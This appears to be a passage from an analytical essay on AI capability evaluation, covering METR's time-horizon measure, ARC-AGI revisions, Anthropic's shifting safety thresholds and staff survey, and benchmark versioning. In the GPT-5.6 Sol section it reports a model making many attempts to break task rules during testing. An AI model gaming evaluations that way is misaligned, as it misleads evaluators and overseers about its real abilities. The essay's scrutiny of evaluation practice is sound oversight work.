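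However, an error that grows or shrinks with task length can change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had given harder tasks to stronger people. If the people who did the long tasks were unusually fast, those tasks are longer than METR estimated, and AI has been improving faster than the chart shows. Changing the tasks can also affect the trend, and the changes in version 1.1 cut the estimated doubling time since 2023 by about a fifth.

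*How to game the METR plot* (2025) pointed out that the suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range where the leading models' horizons fell that year, and that the topics of those tasks were public. A developer could therefore raise its score by training on similar problems, perhaps without meaning to. A commenter replied that the case for exponential progress also rests on six years of earlier results and on similar trends in other datasets. This defends the general trend well but does little to support the horizon estimate for any particular new model.

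### What an extra hour means

METR's formula assumes that doubling the time a task takes people makes it harder for AI by the same amount, whether the task is short or long. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on 26 models and the 228 tasks of version 1.1. They used item response theory, as Epoch AI does for its index, but estimated from the data how the time a task takes people relates to its difficulty for AI.

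They found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes are all about equally difficult for AI. Outside that range, difficulty rises fairly steadily with length. A small improvement can therefore move a model's horizon from three minutes to 30, but moving it from 30 minutes to five hours takes a much larger one. The two changes look the same on METR's chart because both are tenfold increases. Their curve predicted results on left-out families of tasks better than METR's approach did on all 12 measures they used, largely because it was better for models with horizons between two and 15 minutes.

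Nguyen and Fithian then plotted each model's estimated ability directly, without converting it into hours. After they stretched and shifted the scale to match METR's chart, the abilities matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). Their corrected time horizons matched METR's less closely. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of how AI ability has grown, even where its labels in minutes are misleading.

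Nguyen and Fithian list five conditions for reading a time horizon as a measure of ability, but they test only whether human time predicts difficulty and whether equal steps mean the same thing across the scale. They assume that the tasks represent real work, that one number can describe a model's ability, and that human times are meaningful and well measured. METR considers the choice of tasks the biggest source of uncertainty in its estimates, and fitting a better curve can't remove that uncertainty.

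### Models that seem "obviously" different

In April 2026, critics of the measure argued that it couldn't distinguish Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, from GPT-4, released in March 2023, because the two models' confidence intervals overlap substantially on METR's chart. The critics' intuition was that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was "obviously" more capable.

The critics were wrong to infer from overlapping intervals that METR couldn't separate the models. It is still reasonable to expect a measure to separate groups that ought to differ, and to give some weight to programmers' opinions about which model is better at coding.

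Most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, and both models attempt the same ones. Suppose an older model's horizon could be anywhere from 4 to 16 minutes, depending on which tasks METR includes, and a newer model's is always twice as long. The newer model's interval is then 8 to 32 minutes, which overlaps with the older model's even though the newer model is always ahead. A METR researcher replied to the critics along these lines, saying that differences between models are generally significant despite the wide intervals. The right test is to calculate the ratio between the two horizons for each possible selection of tasks and see how often the newer model leads.

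The objection is also more about precision than validity. METR could narrow the intervals by adding tasks of the right length, without changing what it measures. If it kept only the tasks on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat GPT-4, the two models' estimates would separate as the critics expected, but that would not be evidence that the critics were right.

The critics were also wrong about METR's testing software, which they called "almost certainly worse" than Claude Code and Codex, the tools many programmers use to run these models. METR had already tested both tools and found no significant difference, and the critics corrected their article.

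The case against the estimate for Opus 4.6 was stronger. The top of its interval, 66 hours, is about two and a half doublings above the central estimate of 12 hours, or nearly 11 months of progress at 131 days per doubling. METR could not tell from its measure whether Opus 4.6 was roughly on trend or most of a year ahead of it.

### GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 the uncertainty became much worse. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before drawing conclusions about its risks, and detected more attempts to break the rules of the tasks than it had with any other public model in the same test setup. The horizon depended mostly on what METR did with those attempts:

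| Treatment of rule-breaking attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

The evaluators in the harmful-compliance example had the same three options for failed attempts. METR normally counts rule-breaking attempts as failures, which fits a measure of what a model can do within the rules. But a model that breaks the rules might have been able to complete the task honestly, so this may underestimate its ability. Counting these attempts as successes gives the model credit for work it may not have been able to do. Leaving them out removed all the results for several of the long tasks that matter most.

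METR did not consider any of the three numbers a "robust measurement". But based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, it concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks. It therefore judged that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework.

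This can be a sound use of prior knowledge when a test can't distinguish between very different possibilities. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours in November 2025, so the seven-month doubling time implies about 11 hours for a leading model in June 2026. Starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February and using the faster doubling time of 131 days gives about 24 hours. A horizon of 270 hours would have put Sol well over a year ahead of even the faster forecast.

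METR's reporting also weakens the suspicion that it was looking for a convenient number. Its usual rule, adopted before it saw Sol's results, gave 11.3 hours, close to the slower forecast. METR could have published only that figure, but it published all three estimates and explained that its conclusion came from other evidence.

The case against METR's reading is that it rests almost entirely on the prior. If Sol had been far more capable than its predecessors and had also broken the rules on most long tasks, METR could have obtained much the same three numbers. The numbers are therefore weak evidence on whether Sol was far ahead, with a likelihood ratio close to 1. The trend can't settle the question either, because the question was whether Sol had departed from it. Trend-based forecasting had also already gone wrong earlier that year. In January Cotra predicted a leading horizon of about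 24 hours by the end of 2026, and by early March she thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative.

The remaining evidence came from the developer. METR didn't publish OpenAI's benchmark scores in its summary, so readers can't judge how strongly those scores count against a large jump. OpenAI also had the right to review the post before publication. METR understood this as a check for confidential information and reports making no changes to its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

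METR's conclusion was probably reasonable, but it was an expert judgement, not a test result. A reader who already expected Sol to follow the trend would count the same expectation twice by treating METR's agreement as further evidence. Rerunning the long tasks with clearer instructions would provide better evidence, since METR believes the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often a model breaks the rules.

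### The suite of November 2026

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described version 1.1 of its task suite as nearly saturated, and in May METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It replaced the suite in November, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were getting harder to measure. The old tasks could no longer separate the best models, which was a strong reason to replace them whether or not anyone disliked a model's rank.

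The new suite includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. That falls between version 1.1's estimates of 4.3 months since 2023 and 2.9 months since 2024. METR's original estimate was seven months, though some press coverage compared the new figure with a four-month doubling time on the original chart.

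The new level is also close to what the old trend predicted. If Opus 4.6's 12 hours had doubled every 131 days, the leading horizon would have reached about 55 hours by late November, compared with a work week of about 40 hours. This is a useful check on the trend because GPT-6 Astra is in effect a held-out case. The check is weaker if the lengths of the new tasks are mostly estimates, as they were for the long tasks in version 1.1. Even METR's earlier, incomplete set of human times took several years of researchers' work to collect, and timing people on tasks that last a week or more is harder still. A month before the update, Nguyen and Fithian had also warned that difficulty for AI might stop rising steadily with human time once tasks take longer than a day. In that case, an extra 20 hours could add very little difficulty, as an extra 20 minutes does for tasks that take two to 30 minutes.

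METR also tested work that a program can't easily score. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks cover a part of AI research that the earlier suites left out, but the results depend on the judgment of METR's staff. A fair comparison would mix in evaluations designed by people and hide from the scorers who or what designed each one.

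The November results also partly support METR's judgement of GPT-5.6 Sol. If Sol could really complete 270-hour tasks in June, OpenAI's later GPT-6 Astra would have to be much worse at long tasks than Sol, which is unlikely. But if METR again counted rule-breaking as failure, that scoring could have lowered both models' estimated horizons. A stronger check would compare the two on long tasks where neither tried to break the rules.

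## Changing the test or the threshold after a model passes

METR replaced its task suite because the best models were passing too many tasks for the results to distinguish between them. A pass is harder to interpret when people expected the test to show whether a model has a certain ability, such as reasoning about unfamiliar problems or doing a researcher's job. Either the model has that ability, or a model can pass the test without it.

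### What a pass can mean

A pass sometimes does show that the test was a poorer measure of ability than people thought. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 largely by searching through positions, and people learned that winning at chess takes less general intelligence than many had supposed. But a sceptic can say the same after every pass, and someone who always does will never learn anything from a test.

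Many tests can show that someone isn't ready but can't show that they are. The written driving exam, for example, identifies learners who aren't ready for the road, but a learner who passes may still be unable to park. Nobody accuses the examiners of moving the goalposts when they also require a road test, because they announced that requirement beforehand.

Even so, a pass on such a test should change people's estimates. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has some property, and that models pass 95% of the time if they have it and 50% of the time if they don't. A failure then lowers the chance to 2.4%, and a pass raises it to 32%. The average of these two figures, weighted by how often each result occurs, has to be 20%, so if a failure would have been reassuring, a pass must be at least a little worrying. A developer that cited its earlier models' failures as evidence of safety therefore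 can't call a later pass uninformative.

A sceptic can fairly change the test or the threshold after a model passes if they said beforehand what a pass would leave open and what further result would settle it. Otherwise, they need evidence against the test that doesn't depend on which model passed. R-Judge's critics had such evidence, because a program that always answers "unsafe" outscored several real models.

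### The ARC-AGI puzzles

The software engineer François Chollet published the first version of ARC-AGI in 2019 with the paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, which defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Language models did badly for years, and GPT-4o scored about 5% in 2024.

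In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on the ARC-AGI benchmark, or 87.5% with far more computing power. The ARC Prize, a competition that François Chollet co-founded, had offered its grand prize for a score of 85%, so many people treated that as the passing score. Chollet called o3's result a breakthrough in adapting to new tasks. But he said o3 was not artificial general intelligence (AGI), because it still failed some puzzles that people find easy.

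François Chollet, who created ARC-AGI, could largely show that his scepticism about the test was not a reaction to o3's result. He had said repeatedly in 2024 that ARC-AGI was not a conclusive test of AGI, and the organisers had announced a second version before o3's result. There was also independent evidence of a weakness in the first version. In a 2020 competition, the entrants' programs together solved 49% of the hidden puzzles, largely by brute-force search, and nobody considered those programs intelligent.

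| Version | What the solver has to do | Early score | Scores by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Infer a rule from a few examples | 5% (GPT-4o) | 94% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | Combine several rules, in puzzles that resist brute force | 3% (o3) | 95.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | Explore a game without instructions and work out its goal | Under 1% (all leading models) | 79% (Claude Fable 5.2); 70.3% or 100% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |

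The early score on the second version comes from *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet and colleagues, 2025), and the one on the third comes from the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which also reports that people could solve every game. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports the 94% and a score of 69% on ARC-AGI-2. Anthropic trained the model on the first version's public puzzles but not specifically for the second, so the 69% is better evidence than the 94% that the model can handle unfamiliar puzzles.

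Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with a test setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one. ARC Prize verified both scores, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). His *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) gives Fable's score as 79% with the standard setup, so the choice of setup for Astra determines which of the two models ranks higher.

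The organisers previewed the third version of ARC-AGI in July 2025, when the best public model scored below 20% on ARC-AGI-2, so they were not reacting to models passing the second version. Their reason was that fixed puzzles can't show whether a system explores or sets itself goals. Models took about five years to get close to the top score on the first version, 20 months on the second and eight months on the third.

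### When new versions should stop

When Chollet discussed o3's result, he wrote that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are "easy for regular humans but hard for AI". This stopping rule is a good answer to the charge of moving the goalposts, because he published it before either later version of the benchmark came out and has kept to it. The designers also test their puzzles on ordinary people, so the standard doesn't depend on where anyone thinks a particular model should rank.

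The rule still favours sceptics. A benchmark built from tasks that current models fail will have low scores, as Humanity's Last Exam did. Low scores prove that a gap exists but are little help in measuring its size. Tasks that are easy for AI and hard for people don't count, so a model could do most paid work better than people and still fail the next set of puzzles.

There is also no way to show that creating such tasks has become impossible, because failing to find one doesn't prove that none exist, and the rule doesn't say how long to search. Designers could fix this by writing, say, 100 candidate tasks without consulting any model, keeping those that most people solve, and reporting the share of these that the best model fails. If that share fell from 60% one year to 5% the next, readers would see the gap closing, even though the designers could still fill a new benchmark with tasks like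 the remaining 5%. The designers could also state in advance the share at which they would stop.

### The tests that Claude Opus 4.6 passed

Passing a test for dangerous capabilities is a warning sign. When Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the company's voluntary safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, had a threshold called AI R&D-4. A model would cross this threshold if it could do all the work of an entry-level researcher working remotely for Anthropic. The company would then have to meet a certain security standard and make a written case that it had reduced the risks from misaligned goals to an acceptable level.

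Anthropic had built research tasks to show that models were still below this threshold. Opus 4.6 passed most of them:

| Task | Threshold | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed up low-level code | 100 times | 190 times, or 427 with experimental software |
| Speed up the training of a small language model | 4 times | 34 times |
| Improve a weaker model's play in a text-based task | 0.9 | 0.975 |
| Small alignment and machine-learning projects | 0.6 | 0.612 |
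| Write a compiler for an unfamiliar language | 90% of complex tests | 65.8% |
| Forecast a time series, hard version | Error of 5.3 or less | 5.86 |

Anthropic described a score below 0.6 on the small projects as ruling out the AI R&D-4 threshold, and a score above 0.6 as a reason to look more closely. It could therefore deny that Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold without contradicting itself. It also rightly treated the passes as weakening its case that the model had not crossed the threshold, calling that case more tenuous than for any earlier model.

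But Anthropic had not fixed in advance what the closer look would involve or which result would mean that a model had crossed the threshold. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* quotes an October 2024 wording of the threshold that would have made this harder to leave open, because it referred to automating a researcher's work "as assessed by performance on representative tasks". The wording in the Opus 4.6 system card has no such clause.

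### Sixteen members of staff

Anthropic based its finding mainly on a survey of 16 of its technical staff. It asked them whether better tooling could turn Opus 4.6 into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic had set no pass mark, but it expected a model above the threshold to get many positive answers. Eleven people said replacement was unlikely, three said it was likely with such improvements, and two said it was already possible.

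Anthropic then followed up with only those five people, explaining that several of them had given other answers that didn't fit, such as doubting that the model could manage week-long tasks even with human help. It reported that all five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It gave the final result as 0 out of 16. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published later that month, repeated that no participant thought Opus 4.6 met the threshold.

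Contradictory answers are a good reason to ask again, but following up with only the five was one-sided, because some of the other eleven may also have misunderstood the question or contradicted themselves. One participant estimated that the model raised their productivity by 700%. If that person also thought replacement unlikely, they should have been asked how the two answers fit together.

The choice of participants also affected the answers. Earlier surveys focused on the heaviest users, while this one deliberately included other staff. Anthropic reasoned that heavy users may have work that is unusually easy to automate, though it acknowledged that people need experience with a model to judge it. Either choice is defensible, but the change makes it impossible to compare the median productivity gain of 100% with the higher figures from earlier surveys.

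Critics objected as soon as the system card came out. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, wondered whether the follow-ups had effectively reminded people how important it was not to answer yes. He also quoted Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, who thought relying on the survey went against the spirit of Anthropic's original policy. Even so, Mowshowitz thought releasing the model was the right decision.

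### METR's two reviews

METR saw the questionnaire and other unpublished material when it reviewed this part of the Risk Report. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May 2026, found no sign that the follow-ups had put strong pressure on staff, although METR had only Anthropic's summaries of them. It also found that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no, and told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". The accurate result was that, after the follow-ups, fifteen people thought replacement was less than 50% likely and one didn't say.

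The questionnaire worried METR more. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 people had put the chance at 30%, the survey would have produced the same unanimous result. Staff learned from the title and opening lines that their answers would help decide whether a stricter safety level applied, and the table with the key question referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see". METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk.

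METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. Its own tests supported this conclusion, and after months of public use there was no credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. Anthropic had also shown METR examples of the model's mistakes. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the Risk Report.

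Anthropic mentioned in the system card that Opus 4.6 had failed a significant number of real research tasks that an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward, but it gave this a short paragraph and no figures. These failures are more relevant than the survey or the benchmark tasks, because a model that replaces a researcher has to do ordinary work. A count of such tasks, with a sample of both successes and failures, would have made a stronger case than asking 16 people for their opinion.

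METR published two versions of its review, with an appendix on the differences, and advised readers to use the original. The original treats the miscounted answer as a significant issue, while the updated version drops it. Because METR published both, readers can see that it dropped the criticism because it expected Anthropic to correct the Risk Report, not because it had changed its mind. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, but it requested no redactions.

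### Thresholds that moved

The Opus 4.6 system card also changed a threshold for biological risk. In one trial, people with relevant doctorates used a model to help write a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus, and graders counted critical failures out of a possible 18. Anthropic had planned to treat an average below 4.5 as an important warning. It lowered this to 1.8, which makes the warning harder to trigger, and announced the change alongside the new result:

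| Model | Time allowed | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 days | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 days | 6.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 days | 5.6 |

Opus 4.6 would not have triggered the warning under either threshold, so the change didn't affect its result. Anthropic also had the right kind of reason for the change. After consulting experts, it believed the new figure better reflected the obstacles people face when carrying out a protocol in a laboratory. But it published no evidence for 1.8 in particular, and Opus 4.5 had already come within about one failure of the old threshold. The number of failures also falls steadily as the time allowed increases, so the trial's results may depend more on the deadline than on the model. Keeping the time allowed constant would have been at least as useful as changing the threshold.

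The threshold for AI research changed more. On 24 February, less than three weeks after ruling out AI R&D-4 for Opus 4.6, Anthropic replaced its whole policy. Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold also counts as crossed if the pace of AI progress doubles and automated research is plausibly a large part of the reason.

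In Anthropic's example of the doubling, developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and their methods become three times as efficient, so a year's progress is a factor of 9. At double the pace, a year would bring two years' progress, a factor of 81. Doubling researchers' productivity wouldn't necessarily double the pace of progress, so the survey's median gain of 100% would not by itself cross the new threshold.

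The second condition is an improvement because it concerns the danger rather than a job title. It also answers one of METR's objections, that AI could speed up research enormously without fully automating it, for example if people only chose the direction and models did everything else. But replacing everyone is much harder than replacing an entry-level researcher. In February, Anthropic expected "with high probability" that models could cross the old threshold in the near future. Since it no longer uses that threshold, outsiders may never learn which model would have crossed it first. Anthropic could have kept reporting the old finding next to the new one with little extra work.

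Anthropic had changed its thresholds before. In 2024, according to *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company turned a threshold for models that can copy themselves and survive on their own into a "checkpoint", which prompts more testing instead of automatically requiring stronger safeguards. In May 2026 it revised its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons, explaining that the new wording tracks the threat more closely (Anthropic, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, worries that the threshold now covers only one route to such weapons, in which a model substitutes for scarce human experts.

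Mowshowitz expects that if a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, its developer will change the threshold or find another way around it. He accepts that good evidence can justify a more lenient rule, since a company that could never relax its rules would avoid writing strict ones. But he wants a much higher bar for changes made while a release is pending. A developer gains most from a change at that point, and Rawls would have excluded its judgement for that reason.

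### How later findings were reached

Anthropic has since relied on a wider range of evidence. The contents of the Claude Opus 5 system card list the trend in a capability index called AECI and internal measures of AI's effects. For Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic again rated the risk from automated research as low. It judged the model to be well below its human researchers and found that internal progress was speeding up no more than the existing trend implied. It also said METR's outside testing was consistent with this.

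In the August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic found that the pace of progress had not doubled, but wrote that "we are less confident in this assessment" (quoted in SiliconANGLE). Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) adds that the company saw signs of acceleration in automated research. Model 2 is a system Anthropic keeps for internal use.

Two of the measures in that report give different impressions of whether Model 2 is a routine step or a large one. According to Mowshowitz, it is only 1.5 points ahead on AECI, which he equates with about a month of progress. But it scored 62.8% on a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, against 50.3% for Claude Mythos 5 and 54.8% for the older Mythos Preview. Anthropic could have made either case by publishing only one of these results, so it helps that readers have both.

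In October, METR reviewed a different part of the August report, on the risk of misaligned models causing catastrophic harm. Its best guess was again that Anthropic had reached the right conclusion, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. But it considered the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Anthropic may therefore get no warning when models become capable enough to make the conclusion wrong.

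### How well people judge AI

All these findings depend on people's judgement of AI, in conditions that rarely offer the stable cues and quick feedback that make intuition trustworthy. A METR trial in early 2025 shows how wrong people can be even about their own work. The 16 experienced programmers in the trial had worked on their open-source projects for about five years on average. They supplied 246 real tasks, and METR randomly allowed or barred AI tools on each.

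| | Time needed with AI, compared with working without it |
|---|---|
| Programmers' forecast | 24% less |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured | 19% more |

Outside experts did worse, with economists forecasting a 39% reduction in time and machine-learning researchers 38%. The confidence interval for the measured slowdown is wide, from 2% to 39%, but a 20% reduction in time is far outside it. Finishing a task didn't correct the programmers' impression, because they never saw how long the same task would have taken the other way.

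By February 2026, METR had new data suggesting that recent models do speed programmers up, but it no longer considered the trial's design reliable. Some programmers refused to take part, or held back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most, because they didn't want to risk having to work without it, so the measured gain was probably too small. Many programmers now also run several AI agents at once, which makes the time spent on each task a poor measure of how much they get done.

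METR cited the 2025 trial as a reason to distrust Anthropic's survey, but taken alone, the trial makes the survey look more reassuring. If Anthropic's staff overrate AI as the programmers in the trial did, and most of the staff still thought Opus 4.6 couldn't replace a junior colleague, it probably couldn't. But the staff also had to predict what better tools would achieve in three months, and people have tended to underestimate AI in their forecasts.

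The writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of such forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). The general public and superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, missed by the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress, while the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd, who was more bullish than most, predicted a top score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of the year, but models reached 94% by September.

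The programmers overestimated how much current tools helped them, and the forecasters underestimated how fast the tools would improve. Anthropic's question required both judgements at once, so nobody can correct the answers by shifting them all up or down. If Anthropic asked separately what the model can do today and what it will do in three months, it could at least score the second answer then. Staff who had been wrong would find out, which they need to do to improve their judgement.

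### Which mistake costs more

When people disagree about whether an alarm is real, they also need to decide what to do in the meantime. Suppose *K* is the cost of keeping an alarm that turns out to be false, *D* is the cost of discarding one that turns out to be true, and *p* is the chance that it is true. Keeping the alarm has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *K*, and discarding it has an expected cost of *p* × *D*. Keeping it is therefore the better choice whenever

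*p* > *K* / (*K* + *D*)

| How much worse it is to discard a true alarm | Keep the alarm if its chance of being true is above |
|---|---|
| Equally bad | 50% |
| 9 times as bad | 10% |
| 99 times as bad | 1% |

The lowest option in Anthropic's survey, a chance below 50%, would be informative enough only if a false alarm and a missed danger were equally bad. Mowshowitz similarly argued that a 10% chance should already count as crossing the threshold. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1%, or letting staff give any percentage. If a true alarm means that a model could help cause a catastrophe, the burden of proof should be on whoever wants to dismiss the alarm.

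Keeping a false alarm also imposes a burden, which depends on what the alarm requires. For Opus 4.6 the burden was small. Anthropic already had the required security in place, and it wrote a report on sabotage risk even though it judged the model to be below the threshold. It had promised to do so when it released Opus 4.5, to avoid depending on subjective findings. That was probably the best decision in the whole episode, because the most important precaution no longer depended on the opinions of 16 people.

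A pause in development would have much greater downsides. Anthropic argues in its policy that if one company stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. That could be true, and it would justify requiring a higher chance of danger before pausing. But a developer bears much of the loss from its own pause and only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe, so outsiders should check its estimates of both. Anthropic also raises the possibility of earlier thresholds with less demanding safeguards, which would allow lighter precautions at a 1% chance of danger and stricter ones at a higher chance.

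The ARC-AGI dispute has lower stakes. If people wrongly deny that a model has general intelligence, governments may prepare too late, and if they wrongly accept it, companies may trust the model with work it can't do. Neither mistake is clearly worse, so it is reasonable to leave the burden of proof with whoever claims the model has general intelligence, as scientists usually do. Chollet can ask for another test without removing anyone's protection.

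When one mistake would do more harm than the other, a company has reason to act on weaker evidence, but not to change the evidence. If Anthropic's staff raised their estimates to be on the safe side, and the company then also applied a 1% limit, it would be counting the same caution twice. Staff should report the probability they actually believe, and the company should publish those figures before deciding how much risk to accept.

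## Versioning and disclosure rules that let others check a revision

Outsiders could judge METR's switch to a larger task suite because METR published each model's old and new time horizons side by side. The World Bank published a single Doing Business ranking each year, so its chief economist had to recalculate Chile's rank to show how much the changes in method had affected it.

### Version numbers and change logs

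If evaluators change a benchmark without saying so, readers may think a model has improved when the test has only become easier. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) recommends numbering versions at two levels. A small repair, such as removing a faulty prompt, changes the version number of the task, while a major update produces a new version of the whole benchmark. EleutherAI's evaluation harness, free software that many researchers use to run standard tests, gives each task its own version number and prints it beside the score.

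A change log adds what changed and how it should affect scores. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page has a good one for Epoch's own runs of that coding benchmark:

| Version | Date (2026) | Change | Effect on existing scores, according to Epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0.0 | 12 February | New testing software and higher token limits | Significantly higher; Epoch reran key models |
| 2.0.1 | 13 February | Update to a software library | None expected |
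| 2.0.2 | 13 February | More coding tools; a fix to how the software counts Google models' reasoning | None expected |
| 2.0.3 | 6 March | Tidier handling of tools for newer OpenAI models | None expected |

Anyone who doubts a "none expected" entry can check it by rerunning a model. The log is less helpful about version 2.0.0, because it doesn't give the size of the rise, and Epoch's default chart leaves out the earlier results.

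Epoch also omits 16 of the benchmark's 500 tasks because they don't run reliably on its machines. It calculates that this could change a score by at most 3.2 percentage points, and that the difference for GPT-5 Mini would be about 0.1 points. Developers have used other subsets, with 477 tasks for GPT-5 and 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so readers can't tell from the benchmark's name alone which tasks a model was tested on.

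To check a score, others need the evaluation settings as well as the version number. Anthropic reported 65% for one version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, but Epoch AI measured 55% over 16 runs. Epoch attributes the gap to different settings but can't identify which ones, because evaluators often don't publish their prompts. It plans to link each of its own runs to the exact version of the code used.

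Evaluators can also leave out the reason for a change. The log entry "Failed attempts now count as unsafe" is accurate, but it doesn't mention that the evaluators changed the rule after experts complained about a ranking.

A stricter practice is to make results permanent. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes how the Open LLM Leaderboard, which had tested 4,576 models when it closed in 2025, published every result and let nobody alter it afterwards. Developers therefore couldn't withdraw a bad score. But mistakes are permanent too, unless the leaderboard adds a corrected score beside the original.

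### Rerunning older models

Back-casting means rescoring older models under the new version of the benchmark, so that a change in the test isn't mistaken for a change in the models. The Global Health Security Index did this for countries by rescoring its 2019 data.

The cost of re-evaluating models after a revision depends on what changed. If only the scoring rule is new, evaluators can apply it to saved transcripts at almost no cost, so they have little reason to leave models out. If the items are new, they have to run every model again. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) mentions this as a drawback of benchmarks that keep replacing their questions. Some older models can't be rerun because they are no longer available.

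Evaluators often compromise by rerunning a few models. After the FrontierMath corrections, Epoch first rescored "a selection of notable models", according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. This is reasonable when runs are expensive, but it can distort the trend if evaluators rerun only the older models that people still talk about, because those probably did unusually well. A rule such as rerunning the leading model from each half-year would prevent that.

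### Equating two versions with shared items

When nobody can rerun the old models, evaluators can use a method from school exams called equating. Exam boards write new questions every year but want marks to be comparable across years, so they put some questions, called anchor items, in both years' papers. Results on the anchor items show how the two groups of students differ. Any remaining difference in results comes from the other questions, and the boards adjust the marks for it.

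Suppose two versions of a benchmark have 100 items each, including 40 anchors that appear in both. Evaluators ran an old model on version 1 only and a new model on version 2 only:

| | Anchors (40) | Other items (60) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, version 1 | 20 (50%) | 36 (60%) | 56% |
| New model, version 2 | 28 (70%) | 30 (50%) | 58% |

The totals suggest almost no progress. On the anchors, however, the old model's odds of success are 1 to 1 and the new model's are 7 to 3, or 2.33 times as high. The old model's odds on version 1's other items were 3 to 2. If the same ratio applies to those items, as it would in Epoch's index formula if every item had the same slope, the new model's odds on them would have been 3.5 to 1, and it would have solved 78% of them, or about 47.

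The new model's odds on version 2's other items were only 1 to 1, so those items are harder by a factor of 3.5. Dividing the old model's odds by 3.5 gives 3 to 7, which means it would have solved 18 of them. The evaluators can now estimate the two missing totals:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 56% | 38% (estimated) |
| New model | 75% (estimated) | 58% |

The new model scores 19 or 20 points higher than the old one on either version, and both models score 17 or 18 points lower on version 2 than on version 1. These two differences nearly cancelled out, so the progress barely showed in the published totals.

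The result depends heavily on the anchors. If the new model had seen them in training and would otherwise have solved only 60% of them, its version 1 score should be about 66% instead of 75%. Exam boards can keep their papers secret, but benchmark items may have been online for years, which gives newer models an advantage. Evaluators can look for individual anchors that have become much easier than the rest, though this won't reveal a leak of the whole set.

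Forty anchors are also rather few, since chance could move the new model's 70% by about 14 points either way. The anchors should resemble the rest of the test, and evaluators should choose them before seeing any results so that they can't pick items that favour one model.

Versions of a benchmark can also end up sharing too few questions to serve as anchors. *Position: State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* (2026) describes LiveBench, which replaces about a sixth of its questions each month. Versions three months apart therefore share about half their questions, and those six months apart share almost none. Comparing models tested a year apart would require equating scores through several intermediate versions, and each step adds error.

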